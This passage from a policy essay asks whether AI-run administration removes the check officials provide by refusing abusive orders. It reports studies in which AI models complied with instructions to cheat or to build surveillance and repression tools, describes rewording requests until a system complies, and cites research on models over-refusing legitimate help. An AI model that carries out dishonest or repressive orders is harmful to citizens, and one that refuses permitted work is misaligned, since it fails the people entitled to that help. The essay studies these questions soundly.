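| Standardisation s | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet route succeeds, large system | Either succeeds, large system | Either succeeds, small system |
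|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 25% | 40% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 54% | 55% | 23% |

The large system has x = 0.8 and the small one x = 0.2. In the large system, moderate standardisation reduces the total risk from 52% to 40%. Further standardisation nearly eliminates open abuse but makes the quiet route so reliable that the total rises to 55%, slightly above the 52% with no standards. The small system gets most of the protection with little of the exposure, and its risk levels off instead of climbing steeply.

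Peterson distinguishes auditability, which helps outsiders see what the government did, from a stable and predictable boundary between what passes and what gets flagged, which helps insiders work around it. Reforms usually deliver both together. In his model, more auditability always reduces the risk, and a more predictable boundary always increases it. Governments therefore still have reason to keep good records, and they can keep detailed logs for auditors without letting ministers' staff test 50 drafts against the review system in an afternoon.

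### Three safeguards

Peterson proposes three kinds of safeguard, and each affects a different part of the successor's search:

1. **Limits on attempts.** Access controls and divided duties restrict how many versions political leaders can put through the system.
2. **Separate review.** The people who evaluate an action are independent of those who carry it out, so the leader's staff cannot easily turn feedback into a plan that works.
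3. **Fast remedy.** Courts and other bodies reverse harmful actions before they have lasting effects.

Limits on attempts and fast remedy reduce both the baseline m and the exposure e, because they also obstruct abuse outside the automated system. Separate review reduces only e, by weakening the link between feedback and action. In the large system, halving the strength of that link gives a risk of 34%, as shown in the earlier table, and halving the number of attempts gives about 32%. If a government halved both, along with the chance that a harmful action lasts, the risk would fall to about 10%, below that of the small system with no extra safeguards.

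By the same arithmetic, a government that wanted to keep the quiet risk below 25%, with s at 0.9 and e at 1, could send only about 26% of its decisions through the system. Halving the exposure would roughly double that share, to 53%.

Governments often expand automation first and plan to add safeguards later. Expansion saves money quickly, while independent reviewers need legal authority, staff and money. Peterson also shows that a later democratic government may repair only part of the system it inherits, because a large system is expensive to take apart and each further repair brings a smaller benefit. Voters who elect someone to take back control may therefore get a new minister running nearly the same system.

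### What the model leaves out

The model treats openings in different agencies as independent. Agencies often share software, so a trick that works in one may work in several, and the true risk could be higher. The model also assumes that more precise rules leave the grey zone about as large as before. But precise rules can settle disputes about what the law allows, and Peterson concedes that if they settled enough, the danger from standardisation would shrink or disappear. This is the best objection to his result, and it probably applies better to detailed tax or benefit rules than to broad questions about presidential power.

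The formula also omits human resistance, although Peterson discusses it. Officials may leak a plan or refuse to carry it out, but a leader may also find one willing to bend the rules. If officials seldom resist, a human bureaucracy could be almost as easy to exploit as an automated one. Nobody has yet measured the difference, and Peterson's predictions still need testing. For example, he expects that after a change of government, disputed actions will pass review more often where agencies rely more on standardised AI.

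The invented example's most serious omission is that a successor can change the safeguards he inherits. The presidents of Venezuela and El Salvador replaced judges early on, and a leader who controls the courts can make remedies slower for everyone else. He can also give his staff more access to the review system, or merge the reviewers with the department they are supposed to check. In the example, undoing the safeguards that had halved exposure would raise the risk from 34% back to 54% without any change to the software.

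## Officials who refuse, and what their refusal has prevented

Peterson's formula leaves out officials who might refuse to help a hostile successor. The argument's second premise is that such officials helped limit earlier executives. The record is mixed. Officials helped defeat a coup in Berlin in 1920 and martial law in Seoul in 2024, but most German officials kept working under Hitler, and Hungary's ministries put up little visible resistance after 2010.

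### Refusal and the alternatives

Refusal is open, so a superior knows who has refused and can withdraw the order, argue with the official or give the job to someone else. Officials who dislike an order can also resist it less openly.

| | What the official does | What the leader can see | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Tells a superior she will not do it | Who refused, and usually why | It stops until someone else agrees to do it |
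| Delay | Accepts the order and works slowly | Often only that progress is slow | It happens late, or never if the leader leaves first |
| Leaking | Tells journalists or legislators | The leak, but often not the leaker | It may go ahead, with the public watching |
| Resignation | Leaves the job | Who left | It passes to her successor |
| Sabotage | Pretends to comply and makes the order fail | Nothing, if it works | It fails for reasons the leader cannot identify |

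Delay works best against a leader who is about to leave office. According to *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026), few agencies complied with Trump's Schedule F order on career officials in the last months of his first term, and Biden then rescinded it.

Officials who threaten to resign together can stop a plan that a single resignation seldom would. In January 2021 Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general because Clark was willing to tell Georgia's leaders that the Justice Department had concerns about the state's election. Trump dropped the idea after the department's top officials told him they would resign together.

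### Berlin, 1920

On 13 March 1920, a naval brigade that the German government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, as chancellor. The elected ministers fled. General Hans von Seeckt and most other senior commanders refused to send troops against the rebels, which helped the coup.

Kapp now had the ministries but could not make them work. Senior civil servants told him that they took instructions only from the legal government. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, would not pay out money without an authorised signature. Kapp gave up on 17 March.

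By then about 12 million people had joined a general strike called by the trade unions and the Social Democrats, and Berlin had lost most of its transport and power. The officials' effect is hard to separate from the strikers', because even a cooperative civil service could have done little for Kapp in a city without trams or electricity. The officials did deny him money and the appearance of a normal government. In the eastern provinces, however, many officials sided with Kapp, and the elected government of Prussia later removed some of them.

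### Nixon's tax commissioners

Richard Nixon wanted the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to pursue his opponents. His first commissioner, Randolph Thrower, resisted White House attempts to place loyalists in the agency. In January 1971 Thrower asked to see the president to warn him about the pressure, but a White House aide telephoned to dismiss him. A tape from that May records Nixon saying he wanted a ruthless replacement who would do as he was told and go after enemies.

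The replacement was Johnnie Walters. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, handed Walters a list of staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to have them investigated. Walters took the list to his superior, the Treasury secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and gave it to a congressional committee the following year. The committee's staff found no evidence that the IRS had treated people on the list more harshly than other taxpayers.

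Nixon had chosen Walters because he expected him to obey, so a leader can misjudge even the people he picks himself. But Walters had Shultz's support, the opposition controlled Congress, and the Watergate investigation soon gave the White House bigger problems. The IRS had also given in to political pressure in 1969, while Thrower was commissioner, when it set up a secret unit that eventually kept files on more than 11,000 people and organisations.

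### Seoul, 2024

Late on 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. The constitution allows the National Assembly to end martial law by majority vote, and soldiers and police tried to keep its members out. Lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted to repeal the measure, which forced the cabinet to lift it within hours (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

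Several officers had made this easier. The command responsible for Seoul's airspace held up special forces helicopters for more than half an hour. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander told him to have lawmakers dragged out of the building, and that he instead told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way there. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon had ordered him to help round people up and that he did not. Some soldiers sent to the election commission's offices dawdled on the way.

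Crowds were also blocking military vehicles outside the Assembly, and staff inside were piling furniture against the doors. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, credited both the citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties. This is probably the best judgement available on how much the officials mattered. It also means that much of what they did was delay rather than refusal. Half an hour's delay was enough, and a court could hardly expect a private at a police line to refuse openly.

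Yoon had tried to avoid hearing objections. He called 11 cabinet members to his office just before the broadcast. According to Kim, several of them testified that he told them his decision instead of asking for their views. The Seoul High Court found that he had also violated the rights of nine other members by calling them too late or not at all. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for this and other offences. Yoon has appealed a separate life sentence for rebellion.

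One of those other offences was using the presidential security service to resist his arrest. On 3 January 2025 the guards obeyed him and turned investigators away. When the investigators came back 12 days later with far more police, most of the guards stood aside. The guards faced the same legal question both times, so they had probably changed their minds about who would win.

### Officials who kept working

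Many of the officials who turned Kapp away were still in their jobs in 1933. Unlike Kapp, Adolf Hitler became chancellor by legal appointment, and in March parliament voted to let his government make laws without it. In April the government used this power to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents. The remaining staff kept the ministries running, and from August 1934 they swore a personal oath to Hitler. The regime had destroyed the trade unions by then, so officials who might have refused had no general strike to support them.

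One exception was Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg responsible for people under legal guardianship. In 1940 he worked out that the state was killing disabled patients. He accused a senior Nazi official of murder and forbade hospitals to hand over his wards. The regime pushed him into retirement and continued the killings. Kreyssig survived, so fear of death cannot fully explain why so few of his colleagues resisted as he did.

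Hungary's officials faced much milder pressure after 2010, and it came in small steps. Viktor Orbán's new government passed a law that let ministries dismiss civil servants without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2011 but left it in force for several more months. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, openly criticised the government's judicial reforms, and new constitutional rules ended his term three and a half years early. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2016, after his original term would have ended.

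Few Hungarian officials received orders as plainly illegal as the ones in Seoul. With two-thirds of the seats in parliament, Fidesz could change the law first and give the order afterwards, so an official who would obey only the law was no obstacle. This is a serious problem for the second premise, because executive aggrandisement usually works this way.

A refusal can also fail within a day. In April 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Trump administration wanted to list more than 6,000 living immigrants in the Social Security Administration's database of dead people. It hoped they would leave the country once they were cut off from legal work and many financial services. Greg Pearre, a senior career official in charge of technology staff, objected that the plan was illegal and cruel. Guards escorted him from his office, and the agency added the names to the database.

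### How many people an order needs

Pearre's refusal failed and Colonel Cho's helped partly because entering names in a database takes a few people with access to it, while seizing a parliament takes pilots, air controllers, drivers and hundreds of soldiers.

An order that needs many willing officials can be more likely to fail than one that needs a single reluctant official, if the leader can replace those who refuse. If an order needs ten officials to act and each is 90% likely to cooperate, it succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If it needs just one official, and the leader can dismiss those who refuse and try up to ten candidates, it succeeds about 65% of the time even when each candidate is only 10% likely to agree.

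In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. The attorney general refused and resigned. His deputy also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the third in line, signed the dismissal letter, but the two refusals turned the firing into a national scandal and increased the pressure in Congress for impeachment.

The sums assume that officials decide independently, but officials watch each other and can be emboldened by a colleague's public refusal or silenced by a public dismissal. Leaders also avoid giving orders they expect officials to refuse, and orders that are never given leave no record. Famous cases may therefore overstate how often open refusal succeeds and leave out much of what the threat of refusal prevents.

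The premise that officials can prevent abuses by refusing orders holds fairly well for sudden, blatant abuses that take many people to carry out, especially when strikers, legislators or crowds also resist. It is weak for slow changes made through legislation and for orders that a handful of people can carry out. Even leaving aside whether the software would obey, automation lets a handful of people carry out more and more public work.

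### What officials say they would do

In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2022), Christian Schuster and colleagues surveyed public servants in Brazil about working for politicians who act against the public interest. Officials who were more strongly motivated by public service were more willing to resist, including through sabotage. Recruiting such people may therefore provide some protection, but their resistance may be hidden, and it depends on their own idea of the public interest.

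Other research suggests that most officials do not go that far. For *Walking the Moral Tightrope* (2023), Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan interviewed US federal officials during Trump's first term. Many were deeply troubled, but they mostly responded cautiously and stayed within their roles. In Brazil, Joana Story, Gabriela Lotta and Gustavo Tavares (2023) linked abusive supervision by managers from outside the civil service to silence and disengagement among staff.

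These studies record what people told researchers, and someone who says she would refuse may act differently when a superior is pressing her and she has a mortgage to pay. None of the studies measures how often refusal changed a decision. They do suggest that how much officials refuse depends on whom the government recruits and what happens to those who speak up.

### Raising the cost in the United States

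American law has protected senior career officials from sudden dismissal by requiring notice, a chance to reply and a right of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal employment tribunal. On 3 June 2026 Trump removed these protections from about 8,000 officials by moving them into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, formerly Schedule F. Defense One's *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026) quotes an employment lawyer as saying that they also lose the right to see the evidence against them. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* counts 8,000 employees in just over 4,800 positions, although reports often mention 8,000 positions. About 97% of the positions are in the most senior career grades.

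The administration gave refusal as one of its reasons for the order. Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, said officials could hold any political views, but agencies could remove those whose views made them unwilling to carry out "lawful orders and policy directives", according to Bogardus. He also said there would be no loyalty tests and the order would not be used for mass layoffs.

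Officials' whistleblower complaints used to go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent watchdog, but will now go to their own agency's top lawyer. Kupor said whistleblower protections would survive, but the federal statute that protects employees who refuse to break the law excludes jobs that the government has exempted from the normal hiring system because they involve shaping policy. The White House's *IMPLEMENTING SCHEDULE POLICY/CAREER IN THE EXCEPTED SERVICE* describes the jobs it moves as "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating", the same terms used in that exception.

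The 8,000 are well under half of one percent of the federal workforce, but the president can add more, and the personnel office had earlier estimated that 50,000 might move. Defense One quotes a Defense Department employee who said that the order covered supervisors with no authority over policy. Unions are challenging the order, but the employment lawyer said that individuals probably could not sue until an agency disciplined them. Meanwhile, they have reason to be careful even if the government dismisses no one.

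The heads of many independent agencies have lost more. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving a reason. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

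*Slaughter* is also a case of reclaiming control. Congress had delegated powers to expert commissions on the understanding that they would be independent, and those powers have now passed to the president rather than back to Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, was uneasy about this. He wanted the courts to go further and return the commissions' legislative powers to Congress and their judicial powers to the courts (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). He also noted that if Congress wanted to reduce the agencies' powers itself, it might need enough votes to override a veto. The same day, the Court voted 5–4 to leave Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in her job while she contests her dismissal.

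*Slaughter* left the position of ordinary civil servants unsettled. The Justice Department has dismissed career staff by citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president, instead of following the Civil Service Reform Act's procedure. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) decided that it could not hear appeals from two of them, the senior immigration judges Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, because their jobs carried too much authority for the Act's protections to apply. MSPB's *Case Report for March 27, 2026* (2026) adds that an agency cannot escape review just by mentioning Article II. Fed Circuit Blog (2026) reported that in June the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, agreed to put the question before all its judges.

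In October, Judge Jesse Furman of a New York court ruled that the Justice Department had broken the Civil Service Reform Act by dismissing Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of the former FBI director James Comey, in July 2025. He ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay. Her complaint says that the day before her dismissal, her office had asked her to lead a major corruption case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. *Judge Rules DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey* (Chastain, 2026) quotes Furman as writing that the government's theory contradicted "nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent".

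Comey had not refused an order, but if the department can dismiss a prosecutor because of her father, it can also dismiss one who refuses to drop a case. The Justice Department has appealed, according to *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ’s Workforce* (Lorrain, 2026). Lorrain, a retired FBI agent, expects the Supreme Court to decide the case. In December another judge allowed an immigration judge's challenge to an Article II firing to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

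A lawsuit over firings at the Environmental Protection Agency suggests how much job protections matter to officials who dissent. Seven former employees who had signed an open "declaration of dissent" in their own names allege that the agency chose them for dismissal because they had fewer job protections than other staff (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*).

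### When refusal thwarts the voters

The White House order calls the power to remove such officials "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". It cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could do so for seriously poor performance. A voter who wants a different immigration or trade policy can vote for a new president but cannot vote out the officials who would carry it out, so if those officials may refuse, the election decides less than it appears to.

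James Jeffrey, the American envoy for Syria, gave the critics a strong example. Trump had campaigned against long foreign wars, and his order to withdraw American troops from Syria was lawful. In 2020 Jeffrey told an interviewer that his team had played "shell games" to hide from the leadership how many troops were there. Officials who disagreed with the president deceived him, so neither he nor the voters could respond. Pettit would have to call this domination by officials, whether or not withdrawal was wise.

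Permanent staff may also share a political leaning. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the civil service, and the balance hardly shifted when the presidency changed hands. They also compared the same procurement officers' work under different presidents. When the president came from the other party, cost overruns on an officer's contracts were about 8% higher than the average overrun. The researchers thought the likely cause was lower morale. Voters for one party therefore got slightly worse service from the state, though this falls well short of sabotage.

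The objection also holds outside the United States and for left-wing governments. Weimar's elected Social Democrats had to govern through officials who had served the Kaiser, some of whom helped Kapp in his attempted coup. Managers at Venezuela's state oil company went on strike to force Chávez out. A rule against ever removing disobedient officials would have protected both groups.

One reply is that voters also elect Congress, which wrote the laws that officials follow. An official who refuses to break a statute is therefore carrying out a decision of elected representatives. This is a good reply when the order breaks a statute, but it does not help Jeffrey, and it cannot justify officials who replace a lawful policy with one they prefer.

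Refusing openly answers part of the objection. If an official refuses in writing, gives her reason and accepts that her superior may reassign her, the elected leader stays in charge of the policy, though he has to find someone else to carry it out and may have to defend the order in public. Secret delay and sabotage take the decision away from him. But secrecy often works better, as the soldiers in Seoul showed, and a government that dismisses open objectors gives others a reason to hide their refusal.

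### Unlawful orders and unwelcome ones

Almost everyone in this dispute claims to accept the same distinction between lawful and unlawful orders. Kupor spoke of lawful orders, and defenders of the civil service say that officials should refuse only unlawful ones. But someone must decide which orders are lawful, often quickly.

German law now requires an official who doubts that an order is lawful to tell her immediate superior. If he insists, she must go to the next superior. If that person confirms the order, she has to carry it out, but she is no longer personally responsible for it. She must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity or if she can recognise it as an offence. The procedure makes her state a legal reason and gives her superiors two chances to reconsider. It offers less protection when everyone above her wants the illegal act carried out.

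Seoul was an easy case because the constitution gave the Assembly the right to vote and the order was to stop the vote. The tax commissioners' case is less clear than people tend to remember. Congress did not specifically make it a crime for a president to request an audit of a particular taxpayer until 1998. Walters had good reasons to think the request improper, but a loyal lawyer could have disputed whether it was illegal. Australian officials could likewise have told themselves that Robodebt was lawful until a court ruled on it.

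The legal test fails worst in Germany after 1933, where the government's own decrees authorised much of the persecution. A civil servant who obeyed every lawful order would have dismissed his Jewish colleagues. Allowing officials to refuse lawful but monstrous orders would cover this case, but it would also allow an official who thinks abortion or deportation monstrous to refuse to carry out policies that voters have chosen. German law tries to limit this danger by using the standard of human dignity, which the constitution places above any government, but reasonable people disagree about what dignity requires.

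A leader can also claim the authority to decide what is lawful. In February 2025 Trump ordered that no executive branch employee may advance, as the government's position, a reading of the law that contradicts his own or the attorney general's. A decent argument for this is that thousands of officials who each interpreted a statute their own way would treat citizens unequally. But when an official thinks an order is unlawful, the people who gave it also decide the government's position on whether it is.

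The distinction between unlawful and merely unwelcome orders is therefore usable when someone outside the chain of command can make it in time. Cho had minutes, so nobody could have asked him to wait for a judge. In Pearre's case, the immigrants would still have been in the agency's records a week later, so a court could have heard his objection first with almost no effect on the government. But he had no right to request a hearing, and the guards came the same day he might have needed one.

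## Whether AI administration would obey

The Social Security Administration added the immigrants' names to its death database despite Greg Pearre's objection, but it needed someone else to enter them. The argument's third premise is that AI systems doing such work would by default carry out any order from those in command, so a leader would not have to find a willing person. The evidence supports this fairly well for routine work but is more mixed for openly abusive orders, which some models consistently refuse in tests.

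### One president's preferences in every decision

American presidents have had more formal authority over the executive branch than practical control of it. Rozenshtein points out that one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Even a president who loves policy can follow perhaps 20 or 30 big issues. Officials settle the rest, and some drag their feet or don't know what the president wants.

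Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit. A government could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicted his preferences, then use it to review every memo and recommendation. If the Environmental Protection Agency were drafting a rule on wetlands permits, the model could compare the draft with the president's energy policy. It could also predict what he would think about organic food labels, even if he had never considered them. Staff would occasionally check a few decisions with him and correct the model if it no longer matched his preferences.

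The weak point is predicting what a president wants on questions he has not addressed. If he has praised both farmers and deregulation but taken no position on organic labels, the model would have to guess one, and officials would be following a guess that carried his authority. He might not mind, as long as the guesses favoured his allies.

Rozenshtein's other four mechanisms expand what a president can do, rather than how closely he controls the people doing it:

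- **Emergency powers:** fast AI-enabled attacks on power grids or banks would give presidents more reasons to declare emergencies, and the surveillance set up for one could remain for the next.
- **Perfect enforcement:** software could find every visa overstay or minor violation, although Congress set the penalties on the assumption that agencies would pursue only some of them.
- **Information dominance:** the government could send each citizen tailored messages, in volumes that private speakers could not match.
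- **National security secrecy:** when opaque AI runs inside a classified programme, Congress and the courts have little they can review, and an operation may be over before they hear of it.

Control of the executive would make all four more useful, because a president could direct every agency in the same way at once.

According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency used Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to judge whose work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could search officials' messages for signs of disloyalty. If so, AI would also make refusing orders more dangerous for the officials who remain.

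### Why AI staff would neither resist nor disclose

O'Keefe and colleagues list several reasons why human subordinates sometimes resist orders. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, prosecutors under a later president might charge them if they do break it, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of prison. Unless the law requires otherwise, O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to optimise such systems for obedience to the officials in charge, and ultimately to the president.

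They make a similar argument about disclosure. Americans learned about the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because someone inside the government spoke up. A government will want its AI systems to keep secrets for ordinary security reasons, but systems that do this well will also conceal embarrassing information. Officials may then prefer to give their most controversial work to AI. The speed of these systems could also make it harder for courts to stop unlawful actions, and on the internet it may be unclear whether a government system was responsible.

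Software often keeps better records than people do. But a log only helps if someone outside the leader's control can read it, whereas an official can take what she knows to a newspaper.

An AI system's refusal may have little political effect. Nixon lost two senior officials before he could dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and the public noticed. If an AI system refuses an instruction, an official can reword it or try a different system, and nobody has to resign. As in Peterson's model, repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one.

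### Carrying out dishonest instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison of human and machine obedience. It covers 13 experiments, many of them using a task in which a person rolls a die in private and reports the result. A report of one earns one cent and a report of six earns six cents, so people can earn more by lying.

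*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compared how human agents and GPT-4 followed instructions. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for someone else to do a reporting task, then gave those instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 human agents, who earned a bonus for following them. Both the humans and the model nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the humans complied, compared with 93% of the machine agents.

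Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax game. People earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income, and 35% of whatever they reported went to the Red Cross. When told to cheat fully, 26% of human agents and 61% of machine agents complied. Machines were more than twice as likely as people to comply in both games, although they complied less often in the tax game, where the cheating had a victim and a familiar name, tax evasion.

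The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79% of the instructions to cheat fully, and the other models, including GPT-4 in a second run, complied with 98%. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The experiment is more useful for suggesting that machines comply because they don't bear the moral burden a person bears when cheating for someone else.

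Warnings reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The researchers tried a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting it. They placed each either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded best to warnings. In a government, however, the department would write the warnings, and a minister who wanted the cheating could leave them out.

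How people gave instructions also affected how much dishonesty they asked for. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, about 75% when they had to write an explicit rule for a machine, and about half when they chose data to train it. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. A minister could likewise tell a system to recover as much welfare debt as possible without ordering anyone to raise false debts. Open refusal requires an order to refuse, and a goal like this is much harder to object to.

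The human figures are also an uncertain guide to how real officials would behave, because people who refused in these games gave up a small bonus, while an official who refuses may lose her job. Most German officials kept working after 1933, so the gap in obedience between people and machines is probably smaller in a real ministry than in the laboratory.

### Requests that would help an authoritarian

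In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five more recent models on requests much closer to repression than cheating at dice is. Its 138 scenarios, based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, included building a mass surveillance system, spreading strategic disinformation and tracking down a company's critics. Hall presented them at six levels of difficulty, starting with a plain request. He counted a model as resisting if it refused or withheld the harmful part.

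Compliance varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every plain request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall spread the request over a longer conversation, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, and DeepSeek complied every time. A government that wanted a compliant model in March 2026 could therefore have obtained one from more than one supplier.

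At the hardest level, Hall asked the models to do routine programming work on software that already served an authoritarian purpose, and the code made that purpose clear. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a fault in a database for scoring citizens. Models occasionally added a warning, and in one case Claude refused to improve code for identifying dissidents.

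This is the more worrying result for public administration, since most government work consists of small tasks within systems that someone else designed. Human officials have the same weakness. A clerk who corrects a spelling mistake in a list of names may never ask what the list is for, though she might find out from talking with colleagues.

Hall's test has important limits. Other AI models scored the answers, and he had not yet checked a sample against human judgement. He tested the models without standing instructions, but a department would add its own, which might make the models more obedient. Someone inside a government or an AI company might also be able to alter the model, and a test of the public version cannot detect that. Newer models have since replaced most of the five and may do better, but Hall's results show that good behaviour in one setting can quickly disappear in another.

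### Refusing the citizen instead

Models can also refuse someone they should help. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied how models respond when a user wants help getting around a rule that does not deserve obedience. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests. Some concerned sound rules, as a control. In the others, the body that made the rule had no right to do so, the rule was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. In one request, the user was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship.

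The study put the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. The models gave usable help with the bad rules only 24.6% of the time. Otherwise they refused or offered sympathy and general advice that left the user no better off. They helped with sound rules 4.2% of the time, so they distinguished only slightly between good and bad rules. They helped 32.9% of the time when an illegitimate authority had made the rule. Even when helping required no dangerous knowledge, they declined 59.6% of the time.

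In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience but still declined to help. Human reviewers thought the judging model counted such discussions too generously, though their judgments of which answers had helped closely matched its own. Greater willingness to help did not solve the problem by itself, since Grok 4 helped with 58% of the bad rules but also with a third of the sound ones.

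This caution is defensible, because a model cannot check a stranger's story and many people who want to escape a rule believe it is unjust. Pattison and colleagues also included only cases where the injustice was obvious, but real users and their landlords would rarely agree that a rule was unjust.

Still, the results count against relying on AI refusal as a check. The models' refusals seem to depend more on whether someone wants to break a rule than on whether the rule is just. In Hungary, Fidesz changed the law before it gave the order. A model that behaves this way would probably not have refused the order, and it might have declined to help Hungarians get round the new rules.

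### Rules that developers publish

The rules some developers publish for their models' behavior most directly challenge the premise that AI would obey. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It says that such seizures have needed the cooperation of many people, and compares a model that refuses to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

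A rule like this could be stronger than human conscience in one respect. If every agency used the same model and it reliably refused, a leader could not keep asking different deputies until one agreed, because every copy would give roughly the same answer. Claude's and GPT-5.4's resistance to plain requests suggests that training can produce this kind of refusal.

The rule is harder to follow when the purpose is less obvious. Hall concluded that the models could not properly assess the larger systems they were contributing to, even where their developers' rules clearly required it. The word "illegitimate" is also hard to apply, because executive aggrandisement mostly happens through votes and statutes. A model that helps a ministry draft a law on judges' retirement ages may have no way to detect that the aim is to remove particular judges.

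Many people would also object to a company deciding what a government's software may do. As Hall points out, a request to score "citizen engagement" could describe either ordinary public administration or the start of a system of repression. If the model cannot distinguish the two, a rule strict enough to stop every abuse would also block much legitimate work. The developer has no electoral mandate to decide which requests to refuse. Supporters of the rule can reply that a company may choose what it sells and that the government can buy elsewhere, but the rule offers less protection against abuse the more easily the government can do so.

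### When a supplier refuses

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is the best test so far of what happens when a supplier refuses. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require terms allowing "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he formally found Claude to be a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

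Hegseth had acted under two laws, so the case went to two courts, and they disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

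On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, rather than a contractor who openly enforces its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

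The Pentagon started replacing Anthropic without waiting for the courts. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the department's chief technology officer said other suppliers had taken over about 90% of the classified AI work. He expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Replacing a supplier that refused thus took the department about six months, while Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

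Washington also moved to limit later refusals. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. This is reasonable, since no commander wants a contractor to switch off his software in the middle of an operation. But the requirement also means that a company's main chance to refuse comes before it signs the contract, when it knows least about how the government will use the model.

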